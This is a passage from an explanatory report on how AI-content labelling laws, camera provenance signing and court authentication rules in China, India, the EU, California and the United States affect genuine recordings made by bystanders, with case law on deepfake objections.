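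The third rule is the most dangerous for bystanders, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a platform receives a million unlabelled videos, of which 950,000 are genuine. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine videos. It therefore flags 40,000 fakes and 9,500 genuine videos, so almost one warning in five is wrong. A company could truthfully advertise this detector as 99 per cent accurate on genuine videos. Nobody has published the actual figures for Chinese platforms, and the measures set no maximum error rate.

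The warning may also affect how many people see the video. In March 2025 a spokesperson for one Chinese platform told China Daily (2025) that when its system detects undeclared AI content, the platform can force a label onto the post, lower its ranking, collapse it or suspend the account. This practice predates the measures, which require only the label. But a platform that already demotes such posts now also has a legal duty to look for them. Enforcement began on schedule, and Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two of the largest video and photo platforms, among those that had introduced detection tools, watermarks or notices.

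Article 10 gives some support to a person whose genuine video gets the warning. It prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, concealing or fabricating a label, and from harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. Read literally, it forbids the attack described in the previous section, in which an opponent runs a real recording through an AI tool to get it labelled as synthetic. California's act has no comparable rule for individuals, because it puts its duties on companies.

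But the measures give the wronged person no procedure for contesting the warning. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media require services to offer a channel for users' appeals, so she would complain first to the company that flagged her file. If she gave up, removed the warning herself and reposted the file, she could argue that she had not acted maliciously, but the authorities would decide.

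In India, the amendments cut the deadline for obeying a government or court order to remove content from 36 hours to three, according to LexisNexis (2026). The new deadline applies to all content, not only AI posts (*What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, LexisNexis, 2026). Suppose an official orders a platform to remove the bus stop video as an unlawful deepfake. No moderator could repeat in three hours the work BBC journalists did to authenticate the execution video from Cameroon, so the company's sensible choice is to remove the bus stop video and let the woman argue afterwards.

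Legal risk also favors removal. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that platforms keep their legal protection when they remove content under the rules. A platform may face liability for leaving a fake up, but usually not for removing a genuine recording by mistake.

India's definition of synthetic media, as quoted by Fox Mandal (2026), covers material "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" so that it looks real. The rules exclude routine and good-faith editing, so a witness who blurs the faces of people under arrest should be safe, provided the platform recognises her good faith.

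On paper, though, India offers the clearest path for an appeal. The user first complains to the platform's grievance officer, and the amendments shortened the deadline for an answer, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). She can then appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee without hiring a lawyer. The central government appoints the committee's members, which is fine when the dispute is over a company's mistake but much less reassuring when the government asked for the removal.

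The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a national authority about companies that break its rules, but Article 50 gives them no way to contest a label on their own video. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, and users can appeal within the platform and then to an independent dispute body. It is unclear whether a label that doesn't affect a post's ranking counts as such a restriction, so the bystander may have a stronger right to appeal when a platform hides the video than when it labels the video fake. Labels in the EU may also be hard to remove. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that, under the final guidance, professional users of AI should take proportionate measures, including contracts with their distributors, to keep labels visible when the content is redistributed.

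Individuals cannot sue under California's act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels enforce it. From 2027, platforms must have an interface that "reliably indicates" whether the data attached to a file identify it as AI-made or camera-made. These officials could argue that a platform that keeps mislabelling real videos breaks this rule, but they would have little reason to sue over a single mislabelled video.

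Disability Rights California told legislators that some people with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools, and that marking their speech as AI-generated would misdescribe words they had chosen themselves. The legislature exempted tools designed mainly for this use until January 2029. Until then, a witness who describes an arrest through one of these tools avoids a label that might make listeners doubt her.

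### What California requires of cameras

The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment, sets rules for devices, including cameras, phones and voice recorders, that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. The manufacturer must offer users the option of embedding a hidden record of the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. It must also embed hidden records by default. The required information doesn't include the user's name or location.

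This could be the most useful provision in any of the four laws for an unknown witness. The act covers video and sound, while the Pixel, iPhone and Sony services for individuals described earlier sign only still images. A feature that works only in a special mode, like Apple's, would not satisfy the default rule. If the woman at the bus stop had a phone covered by the law, her video should carry a record of its origin without any preparation.

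It is less clear whether a Yemeni activist of the kind WITNESS interviewed could refuse this record. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an earlier draft that required an opt-out in the phone's own camera app, a notice when the owner first used the camera, and an indicator whenever the phone was adding data. The draft also required manufacturers to open their secure signing hardware to other companies' apps. None of these provisions is in the enacted text. The word "option" in the law still suggests that users can turn the record off, but manufacturers don't have to say that the record exists or make the switch easy to find. She would want them to do both. Developers of a human rights app also can't demand access to the phone's signing chip.

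The act may also require less than signing. It uses the term "latent disclosure", whose definition SB 1000 has since deleted, and calls for compliance with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. For decades, cameras have written their make, model and the time into picture files using Exif, a standard published by Japanese industry bodies. A manufacturer could argue that Exif meets the law. If that argument succeeded, the bystander would gain nothing, because anyone can edit those fields. The Senate committee's analysis describes the aim as creating "a paper trail of authenticity", which suggests something harder to forge, but the act leaves the question to enforcers or a court.

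The penalty is not much of a threat to a large company. A manufacturer that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million if courts count one violation a day, but an enormous sum if they count each phone sold. The law's text supports the smaller figure at least as well as the larger one.

### Platforms go first

The duties on platforms begin a year before those on cameras. They apply to social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. The current wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires these platforms to detect provenance data, let users inspect it and, as far as technically feasible, not knowingly strip it. They needn't retain or display personal information. If platforms comply, signed recordings will keep their provenance data on the way to the viewer. The loss of that data has made signatures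 almost invisible on social media.

The ban on stripping provenance data also helps people whom C2PA has not approved. It protects data that follow a widely adopted specification, and a manifest can follow C2PA's specification even if its signer isn't on any list of approved signers. So a group that documents police violence could sign with a certificate it made itself, and a large platform would apparently have to leave the signature in place, though the law doesn't require the platform to call it trusted.

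Platforms must also show users "whether provenance data is embedded" in a file. A platform could comply by displaying a mark only when there are data, or by putting a notice on every unsigned video that no provenance data are available. The notice would show viewers that the bystander's video lacks provenance data, which they cannot see today, much as Chrome's "Not secure" warning showed users which websites were unencrypted.

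The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis from April, summarises the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling a large share of real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. C2PA avoids such terms. A camera's record can support only a narrower claim than "real", about the device and the time, and the police clip would qualify as "real" on the same basis as the bystander's.

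In a later analysis by the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Becker warns that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either inference is justified. SB 1000 therefore dropped the requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label. But platforms will still have to show viewers the hidden data from January, and if camera labels become common, viewers will suspect unlabelled content instead.

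A rough calculation shows when that could happen. It assumes that people replace their phones every four years at a steady rate, that every phone sold from January 2028 signs what it records, that forgers never get signatures, and that a viewer would give the bystander's video an 80 per cent chance of being genuine if no marks existed. The last column also assumes that 60 per cent of fakes carry an AI mark.

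| End of | Genuine recordings signed | Unmarked video, no AI marks | Unmarked video, with AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25 per cent | 75 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 2029 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 2030 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent | 71 per cent |

If AI output is marked, the probability that her unmarked video is genuine stays above 80 per cent until 60 per cent of genuine recordings carry signatures. It then falls quickly, to 33 per cent when 95 per cent are signed. By then, most of the people still affected would be those who couldn't replace an old phone. The real change will be slower, since manufacturers can go on selling older models. That gives platforms some years to learn how to present unsigned recordings fairly.

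AB 2713 also made independent checking harder. The original amendment let platforms satisfy the inspection duty by allowing users to download the file with its data attached. According to the April analysis, copyright owners privately objected that this would encourage piracy. Platforms may now let users download the provenance data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to another file. A journalist who distrusts the platform can't recompute the hash without the recording and has to accept the platform's report.

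### Whose list?

California's act refers to specifications from "an established standards-setting body" without naming one. At present that mostly means C2PA, so the state has given legal weight to an industry standard without choosing its signers. Other governments may want to choose the signers themselves, and the risk of American sanctions, described earlier, would give them a respectable reason to do so.

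Kazakhstan tried something similar with website security. If people add a government's certificate to the list their browser trusts, their internet provider can intercept their connections. When someone visits Facebook, the provider presents a Facebook certificate it made itself. The browser accepts it and shows a secure connection, while the provider decrypts the traffic, reads it, and sends it on to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

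In late 2015 Kazakhstan's main telecoms company announced that users would have to install a "national security certificate" from January 2016, then withdrew the notice. The government also asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to include its certificate by default, but Mozilla did not agree. In July 2019 internet providers in the capital began telling customers to install it themselves, and some who didn't lost access to certain sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Censored Planet project found that the system targeted 37 web addresses, mostly for social media and communication services. The government stopped in August and called it a test.

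Two weeks later Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers, even for people who had installed it. The government tried again in December 2020, during what it described as a cybersecurity exercise, and those companies and Microsoft blocked the new certificate within a couple of weeks.

A few private companies protected millions of people from their own government, which may reassure critics of signing. But the companies could do so only because they controlled the lists, and that is the same concentration of power that worries those critics in C2PA. The companies also had an advantage that the makers of checking tools may lack, because almost everyone in Kazakhstan used a foreign browser.

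Russia created its own certificate authority in 2022, after Western authorities stopped serving some Russian sites. The main Western browsers did not adopt it, but the Russian company Yandex accepted it in its browser, and large Russian banks began to use it. A state with popular domestic platforms could set up its own authority for photographs without C2PA's approval. China has such platforms and its own phone makers.

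A state authority on a checking tool's list could certify a program in a government laboratory as a camera and use it to sign fake footage, and viewers would see a trusted signature. The public would have less reason to resist than Kazakh internet users had, because a national list in a photo-checking app wouldn't expose anyone's messages. It would instead harm people whose own signatures the app stopped accepting. Checking tools abroad that ignored the national list would still accept those signatures, so the state could mislead its own citizens more easily than foreign editors.

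Democratic governments make such demands too. In 2024 the EU adopted revised rules on electronic identity that oblige browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers that member states supervise. Several hundred security researchers had signed a letter warning that this could allow governments to intercept traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated security concerns, but they must justify those precautions to the authorities. The EU has not extended this approach to media. If it did, makers of checking tools could find it hard to refuse a camera signer that a government had approved.

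### States that sign for themselves

Public bodies have begun to sign their own output. Ukraine's Suspilne and other public broadcasters use or have prepared to use Content Credentials, and Arizona's Secretary of State tested them on an official image. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American officials to write guidance on authenticating the government's digital content, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These cases involve institutions proving what they published, and none stops anyone else from signing or makes an unsigned recording less acceptable.

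State-controlled media could join on similar terms. IPTC doesn't judge whether an applicant's news is true, so it would find it hard to exclude a state news agency with professional output from its list. The agency's name on a picture would accurately tell foreign readers where the picture came from. Readers at home might see the same mark as an endorsement, especially if independent newspapers had no certificates because they couldn't register as companies.

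### Names behind the marks

WITNESS uses a fictional reporter to describe the fear that governments could tie journalists' identities to their tools. None of the four laws requires people to register under a real name before a camera will sign their media. California's law even excludes personal information from the data that cameras must offer and platforms must preserve.

China already has the parts of such a system for AI-generated media. Its 2022 rules on synthetic media require services to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card. Combined with the provider's code and the reference number in each file, these records could link an AI-generated picture to the person who asked for it. Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's national computer emergency centre, wrote in an official commentary that the labelling measures would help make AI "auditable, supervised,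 and traceable", according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. A deputy director of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security wrote another of the commentaries.

These rules also apply to genuine recordings that a platform flags by mistake. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that platforms must record in the file whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI, along with the platform's name or a content identifier. If the woman at the bus stop posted her video in China and the platform suspected it was AI, a copy that kept its metadata could carry that identifier to other sites. Anyone with access to the platform's records might then trace the copy back to her account. The measures don't require this tag on a genuine video that the platform accepts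 as real.

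## What courts ask for before accepting a recording

Suppose prosecutors charge the man outside the station with assaulting an officer. They want to show the jury the police clip, and his lawyer wants to show the bystander's video. Before allowing either, the judge would apply a test called authentication, which requires whoever offers evidence to show that it is what they say it is. This test is much older than the labelling and signing laws in the previous section, which don't tell the judge whether to allow the recordings. In the United States it is easy to pass, and it usually depends more on a witness than on any technology.

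### A low threshold

Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011), the party offering an item must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find that a recording is genuine. If so, the jurors see it and decide for themselves whether it is genuine. North Carolina's rule is almost the same. Welty's guide for lawyers there, *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence* (2026), explains that courts were sceptical of digital evidence at first but now admit it much more readily.

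The simplest way to authenticate a video is to call a witness who saw the events and can say that the video shows them fairly and accurately. The witness needn't have filmed it or understand cameras. In North Carolina, a video admitted this way only illustrates the witness's testimony. Jurors may treat a video as proof in its own right if a witness testifies that the camera was working properly and, usually, that nobody has altered the recording. Lawyers call this the "silent witness" method, and courts can accept it on little evidence. In 2023, a North Carolina court accepted home security footage from an officer who had watched it on the night in question and said that, to her knowledge, the system was working.

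Rule 901(b)(9) covers automatic systems more directly, accepting evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Lawyers seldom use it, though it seems suited to body-worn cameras and phones that sign their recordings. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, found nineteen federal opinions that discussed the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two of them. Written opinions cover a small part of what happens in courtrooms, so lawyers may use the provision more often than this suggests. It also requires more than the rest of Rule 901. Courts applying it have asked for proof that a system is accurate, sometimes from an expert, whereas an eyewitness only has to say what the recording shows.

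### A certificate in place of a witness

Machine records used to need a live witness even when nobody seriously doubted them. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives an example from the 2013 court-martial of Private Manning, who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors wanted to use a copy of a WikiLeaks page that an internet archive had saved automatically. The judge would admit the copy only if they brought the archive's records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland.

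Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a written certificate replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a phone, drive or file. In one article's example, a driver accused of a hit-and-run has two photographs of his house on his iPhone, taken a little over an hour before the collision. A technician can certify in writing how the phone records times and coordinates, and needn't come to court unless the other side disputes it.

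According to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, a certificate used to authenticate a recording must contain what the technician would have said in court, including their qualifications and the steps they followed. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect both the certificate and the evidence. In a criminal trial, the defendant's right to confront witnesses also limits how a certificate can be used. It can authenticate a record but probably can't interpret one, so the police probably couldn't use it to tell jurors that a clip shows a punch.

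The technician usually checks that a copy's hash matches the original's. A match doesn't show whether the original was altered before the technician received it. If somebody had altered the bystander's video a week earlier, the hashes of the altered file and its copy would still match. A signature made at capture can reveal that alteration because its hash dates from the moment of filming. This is the best legal argument for signing, and it matters most when the person who filmed can't testify.

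### When the record has gaps

Courts also ask about the chain of custody, the record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A complete chain rules out substitution and tampering, but few items have one, and American courts don't require it.

In *United States of America v. Kenneth Strickland*, decided in August 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government doesn't have to prove chain of custody beyond reasonable doubt. Strickland was on trial for selling fentanyl to an undercover detective. He wanted the judge to tell jurors that the government must prove to that standard that the drugs in court were the ones he had sold. The Third Circuit's own model jury instructions included that statement, but the judges held that it was wrong. The government must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and custody isn't an element.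 A break in custody matters only because it may weaken the proof of an element.

Courts usually say that a gap in the chain of custody affects the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. Jurors see the item, hear about the gap, and decide how much to discount the evidence. The Fifth Circuit (2025) rejected a custody complaint on this ground in one paragraph. This practice follows from Rule 901, because a reasonable juror can often find an item genuine even when nobody can account for every hour of its history.

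Courts can accept a recording even when the person who made it doesn't testify. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Bailey Belt* (2026), a neighbour's security camera recorded part of a fatal attack in South Dakota, and an FBI agent downloaded the clips from the neighbour's phone later the same day. The neighbour died before the trial, so nobody could explain the gaps between the clips, which ran from 24 seconds to over 22 minutes. One gap covered the moment a car ran over the victim. Two of the three judges held that the trial judge was right to admit the footage. The victim's brother and sister recognised voices in it, a boy who had watched the attack described the same shouting and the same car, and a police officer confirmed the fire burning behind the house. Some gaps also fell in stretches where nothing was happening, which made it unlikely that the neighbour had deleted anything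 on purpose.

The dissenting judge pointed out that the agent didn't know the name of the app or the make of the camera. No witness could say whether the app let its owner delete footage. The neighbour was related to everyone at the scene except the two defendants, so she had a possible motive.

In February 2026, by contrast, the New York Court of Appeals excluded three videos in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*. They were a county's only evidence that a man had sexually abused his partner's daughter. A hacker said he had taken them from the family's security camera, and the FBI found them on his computer about two and a half years after their timestamps. Neither the hacker nor anyone in the family testified. A state investigator said that the living room matched the one in the videos, and the girl's mother had identified the two people in screenshots. The court reasoned that most fabricated videos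 use real places and people, so a matching room is weak evidence that the events happened. It also noted that nobody had asked the FBI agent whether he had examined the files for tampering, or whether he was able to.

One of the two dissenting judges objected that no one had claimed the videos were deepfakes, and warned that the ruling would let abusers escape justice. Weber (2026), in *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, thinks the ruling has probably raised the state's standard for admitting video.

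The two courts may disagree less than the results suggest. In the South Dakota case, several people had witnessed the same events, and the FBI had the footage within hours. In New York, no eyewitness testified, and a criminal had held the files for years. A camera signature might not have helped authenticate the New York videos, because the hacker had cut them from a longer feed and a signature on that feed would not have matched the clips.

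### The police clip

According to Yu (2019), in a guide for defence lawyers, Axon is the leading supplier of body-worn cameras in the United States. Its evidence system logs what happens to every file. The Ohio State Highway Patrol's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023) is the log for one such video, and these are some of its entries:

| Time | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 12:58 | Recording starts on a signal from the patrol car |
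| 31 January, 14:47 | Recording stops when somebody presses the button |
| 3 February, 06:08 | Upload starts when the camera goes into its dock |
| 3 February, 06:37 | The system marks the file's authenticity "validated", stores its hash, and deletes the camera's copy |
| 4 February, 11:44 | An officer opens the record and labels the video as evidence |

The police in the example could use a log like this to authenticate their recording without sending an engineer to court. One certificate would explain how the system works, and another would confirm that the copy on the prosecutor's disc has the right hash. They could also have the officer who wore the camera testify that the video shows what happened. With these options, the trusted C2PA signature on the published clip adds very little.

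The log has gaps, though. The Ohio video stayed in the camera for 63 hours after recording stopped, and the first hash in the log dates from the upload. An Axon engineer has said that some models calculate the hash on the camera, which would cover the delay. The log also doesn't cover the time before an officer started filming, but it may still help the defence work out what the officer was doing. In New York State Unified Court System's *People v Torres*, an exhibit listing each press of a camera's buttons includes a note that knowing when an officer tried to start or stop recording can be used to challenge his testimony.

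In the arrest outside the station, the published clip is only twenty seconds long. Its hash would not match that of the full recording, and the defence could use the full recording's log to show how much the police had left out, but only if it could get the log.

Christopher Manska had to go to the Minnesota Supreme Court to get the log for a police recording, in *State of Minnesota v. Christopher Lee Manska*. An officer had stopped him in September 2020 on suspicion of drunk driving. The police car's Axon camera was supposed to save the 30 seconds before it switched on, but the copy that prosecutors gave Manska didn't include them. He suspected that the officer had cut the footage and asked for the log. An Axon engineer had told him by email that officers cannot alter footage, and that comparing the hash of his copy with the hash in the log would prove whether his copy was identical to the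 original.

The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the log because Manska had no evidence of tampering, although the log was the obvious place to look for it. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ordered disclosure, holding that Manska needed to show only that the log might relate to his guilt or innocence. It took no position on whether anyone had altered the video. By then he had been convicted, and four and a half years had passed since the stop.

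### The bystander's video

The woman from the bus stop can authenticate her video in court by testifying that she was there and that it fairly shows what she saw. Nobody will ask whether her phone could sign it. A prosecutor who wants to exclude the video because it might be a deepfake will need a reason to think it is one. Welty cites two 2026 rulings, in North Carolina and Iowa, that rejected defendants' deepfake objections because they had no evidence to support them. She can expect much more doubt from online viewers who have learned to look for a signature. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) includes a possible federal rule for suspected deepfakes, but it isn't in force.

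To authenticate the video in court, the woman who filmed it must give her name and answer hostile questions, even though a signature was supposed to make it credible to people who know nothing about her. If she is too frightened to testify, or nobody can find her, the man who was arrested can authenticate it, because he was there too. But a defendant who testifies gives up his right to stay silent, and prosecutors can then question him about everything that led up to the arrest. Another passer-by would be a better witness, if the defence can find one.

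Suppose the person who made a recording has lost her phone and doesn't want to testify, and the only surviving copy is the one she posted. According to Welty, the lawyer has to show first that the file in court matches the post, and then that the post shows what the lawyer says it does. A witness who downloaded the post or a certificate from the platform can cover the first step, but the platform can't help with the second. In *United States v. Browne*, a case about Facebook messages, a federal appeals court held that the company's certificate could establish which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but not what the messages said, because Facebook neither checks nor relies on their content.

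Other evidence can make up for that gap. In 2019 another appeals court, in the case of a man accused of faking a disability, allowed photographs of him dancing and riding a motorcycle. Investigators had found them on a Facebook page but had not firmly established whose page it was. The judges likened the pictures to prints found on a pavement. They thought it was enough that an investigator recognised the man and that jurors could compare the photographs with him in the courtroom.

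The bus stop video might succeed in the same way. Jurors can recognise the defendant, and the police clip shows the same street, uniforms and clothes, which would support the video's origin. A judge in New York could answer that a forger would have copied exactly those details, perhaps from the police clip. Because the phone is lost, a technician also cannot certify the copy under Rule 902(14). There is no original to compare it with, and the platform has probably recompressed the file. A signed original sent to a friend that night would have helped a lot.

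In American courts each side normally pays for its own experts. Since a certificate leaves it to the other side to raise doubts, anyone who disputes the police log may need to hire a body camera expert. Federal courts can pay for an expert if a defendant can't afford one and the judge agrees that he needs one. If the man sues the police instead, he or his lawyer has to pay, and they usually can't recover the expert's fee even if he wins a federal civil rights case. The same arrangement protects the bystander, who pays nothing to say that she filmed her video, while the police would have to hire an expert to cast serious doubt on it.

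### India's compulsory certificate

India requires a certificate before a court may accept a copy of an electronic record. The rule began as section 65B of the Indian Evidence Act, which the Supreme Court of India's *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020) sets out. The certificate must identify the record, describe how it was produced and give details of the device. The person who signs it must hold "a responsible official position" in relation to the device or the activity it was used for. The conditions also assume a computer that people use and enter information into regularly. They suit a bank's records far better than a recording from a stranger's phone.

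In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the certificate was mandatory. In 2018 two of its judges relaxed this rule in *Shafhi Mohammad*. They reasoned that a party who didn't hold the device could hardly get a certificate for it, and allowed judges to waive the requirement in the interests of justice.

The 2020 case shows why someone might need that waiver. A candidate had won a state assembly seat in Maharashtra by 296 votes, and his opponents said he had handed in nomination papers after the 3 p.m. deadline. The election office's cameras had filmed him handing them in. His opponents repeatedly asked for a certificate for the footage, but officials refused, at one point because the case was still before the courts. The High Court found that the authorities had deliberately avoided issuing one, and accepted the returning officer's oral testimony instead.

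Three Supreme Court judges overruled the 2018 decision and restored the certificate as a condition for admitting copies. The certificate is needed only for a copy, so an owner can instead bring the phone itself to court and testify that it is hers. A party who can't get the certificate can ask the judge, at any stage of the trial, to order whoever controls the device to supply it, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates noted in *Supreme Court* (2020). The judges also excused the election challengers from producing a certificate because they had done everything they could to get one. A party can therefore still get a recording admitted after officials refuse a certificate, but it takes persistence.

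Poor police handling of phones had already weakened bystanders' recordings as evidence. In April 2017 a mob in Rajasthan beat a dairy farmer, Pehlu Khan, whom they suspected of smuggling cows, and he died of his injuries. Two people filmed the attack, and their videos spread across the country. In August 2019 a trial court acquitted six men. Bar and Bench's *Rajasthan court acquits all accused persons in Pehlu Khan lynching case* reports that the judge rejected one video because the police had never seized the phone, so no laboratory could test the recording for tampering. Police seized the phone used for the other video, but The Hans India's *Pehlu Khan lynching Alwar court picks serious shortcomings in probe* reports that they never sent it for examination and had no document showing who owned it. ThePrint quotes the judge's complaint of "gross carelessness" and reports that the defence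 relied on the missing section 65B certificate.

The case had other problems besides the paperwork. According to NDTV (2019), one of the two people who filmed didn't testify, the other turned against the prosecution, and a defence lawyer said the footage was too unclear to identify his clients. An American court might have hesitated too. But investigators were responsible for at least some of the failures, and the victim's family bore the consequences.

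The certificate requirement has also helped defendants. Verdictum's *Certificate U/S. 65B(4) Evidence Act Is A Condition Precedent To Admissibility* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court acquitted a man sentenced to death for the rape and murder of a 23-year-old woman, in a case where the prosecution had no certificate for its security-camera footage. Later that year, according to Verdictum (2025), the court held phone records inadmissible because they lacked a certificate, although it added that they could only have shown which mast a phone had connected to. Such strictness is easier to defend when the state offers the evidence, because the state can get a certificate if it makes the effort. None of these rulings excluded a record because it had been shown to be false.

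India's Parliament replaced the old act in 2023 and made the requirement stricter. *Section 63(4) in Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* (Union of India, 2023) requires a certificate each time somebody submits a record for admission. The certificate form has two parts. The first gives the record's hash, and an expert must sign the second.

Lawyers in Pune challenged this as an extremely heavy burden on ordinary litigants. The Supreme Court of India rejected the challenge in May 2026 in *Pune Bar Association v. Union of India*, reasoning that electronic records are easy to change, that deepfakes have made the problem worse, and that a hash works like a fingerprint. The lawyers also complained that the government has approved only a handful of bodies as examiners of electronic evidence. The judges suggested that a court could accept other people with proven skill in computer forensics, but left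 the question open.

The fingerprint comparison is fair, but the hash on the form dates from when somebody fills it in, which could be years after the event, so it proves only that nobody has changed the file since then. A camera's signature would cover the earlier period, but the law would still require a person to sign as the expert. If the woman at the bus stop had filmed in Pune and kept her phone, she could bring it to court and testify. With only a copy, she or the man's lawyer would have to find and pay an expert before the judge could consider the video, even if the police never disputed it.

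### Courts that admit first and weigh later

The International Criminal Court requires no such certificate. Its rules let judges freely assess all the evidence the parties submit, and several trial chambers have accepted nearly everything and left questions of authenticity and weight to the final judgment. Professional judges decide these cases without a jury, so there is less need to exclude doubtful material. In 2017 the court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied heavily on execution videos from social media. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before the videos could be tested at trial. The Congolese tribunal in the eyeWitness case had similar freedom to assess evidence.

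This approach lets judges consider a video from an unknown person, whatever phone she used. But the parties may not learn how much the judges believed it until the verdict, when it is too late to look for better evidence.

Investigators therefore try to preserve such material carefully from the start. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, sets standards for people who collect evidence from the internet. It advises them to record a post's address and the time of capture, save the page and its underlying data, hash the files and log everyone who handles them. The protocol does not bind courts. But because the collector does this work, a witness benefits even if she has lost her phone and does not know what a hash is.

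Starling Lab, founded by Stanford University and the University of Southern California, has added cryptographic records to this kind of work. In 2022 it and the technology company Hala Systems gave the International Criminal Court's prosecutor a file on attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine. They had preserved online posts and registered their hashes on blockchains, so that anyone could later check that the saved copies had not changed since collection. Judging whether a post was honest when it went up still requires comparing it with satellite pictures, other videos and witness accounts. A submission to the prosecutor also comes long before any judge rules on the evidence, so it doesn't show what a court will accept.

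Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) acknowledges that small organisations and individual investigators find it harder than established institutions to persuade a court to give their material weight. It proposes a network of servers at places such as Harvard. When a researcher saves a web page, several institutions save it at the same time, and their matching copies support hers. The idea is sensible and puts little burden on the researcher, but it relies on the institutions' reputations rather than her own.

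### Content Credentials in court

As of December 2026, no published court decision is known to have depended on Content Credentials. *C2PA and media authentication*, by Magnet Forensics, which sells tools to investigators, rates the credentials' current evidentiary value as low. It describes them as working reasonably well when a creator chooses to declare AI use and the data survive. They can't help an examiner with a file that never had them or has lost them, as is true of most files investigators receive.

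In an American court, a lawyer could offer a signed photograph under Rule 902(13), with a certificate from someone qualified to explain how the camera signs images and why the result is accurate. The opposing lawyer could then bring up the Nikon that signed a picture of a pug flying an airliner, or the location that researchers changed in a Pixel file without triggering a warning. Under Rule 901, those objections would probably affect only how much weight the photograph gets, but under the provision for automatic systems a judge might ask for proof of accuracy before admitting it. An expert could answer by showing that the camera had no known flaw when it took the picture.

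The police can get that explanation from a supplier whose business includes supporting evidence in court. A bystander with a signing phone would have to find her own expert, unless phone makers supplied certificates on request, as social media companies already do for their records. Each certificate would have to describe the particular phone, its software version and any flaws known at the time, because a form letter that merely says the system is secure would not satisfy Rule 902.

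## Proposed court rules for recordings said to be fake

Suppose the man arrested outside the station offers the bystander's video at his trial, and the prosecutor says that AI made it. Under the current Rule 901, the bystander's testimony that she filmed it is enough to put it before the jury. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts rule changes for American federal courts, has been working on a different procedure for such objections. That procedure could keep some genuine recordings from the jury, especially those without a documented history.

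### How courts treat the objection now

Most American courts ignore a claim of fakery unless something supports it. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Amyda*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that this video was one, and the court upheld the conviction.

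In *Matter of M.S.*, the child abuse case in the previous section, New York's highest court was much less willing to rely on a familiar room. Judge Singas, dissenting, asked what expert testimony the majority would now require "whenever a litigant cries 'deepfake'", and pointed to the federal committee's draft as a better approach.

Rejecting a claim that a recording is fake can take a lot of work, even when the claim is unsupported. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a Nevada case that followed a scuffle with casino security, the plaintiff said that someone had added words he never said to the footage. He pointed to a jolt of about two and a half seconds in the casino's recording. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department could not add material to its recordings, and the casino's owner filed a forensic analyst's report. The plaintiff offered nothing to rebut either,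 and the judge watched the footage himself before rejecting the claim.

Courts also receive recordings that are in fact fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness whose mouth did not match her words. The judge found that AI had made them and dismissed the case. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

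### How the draft took shape

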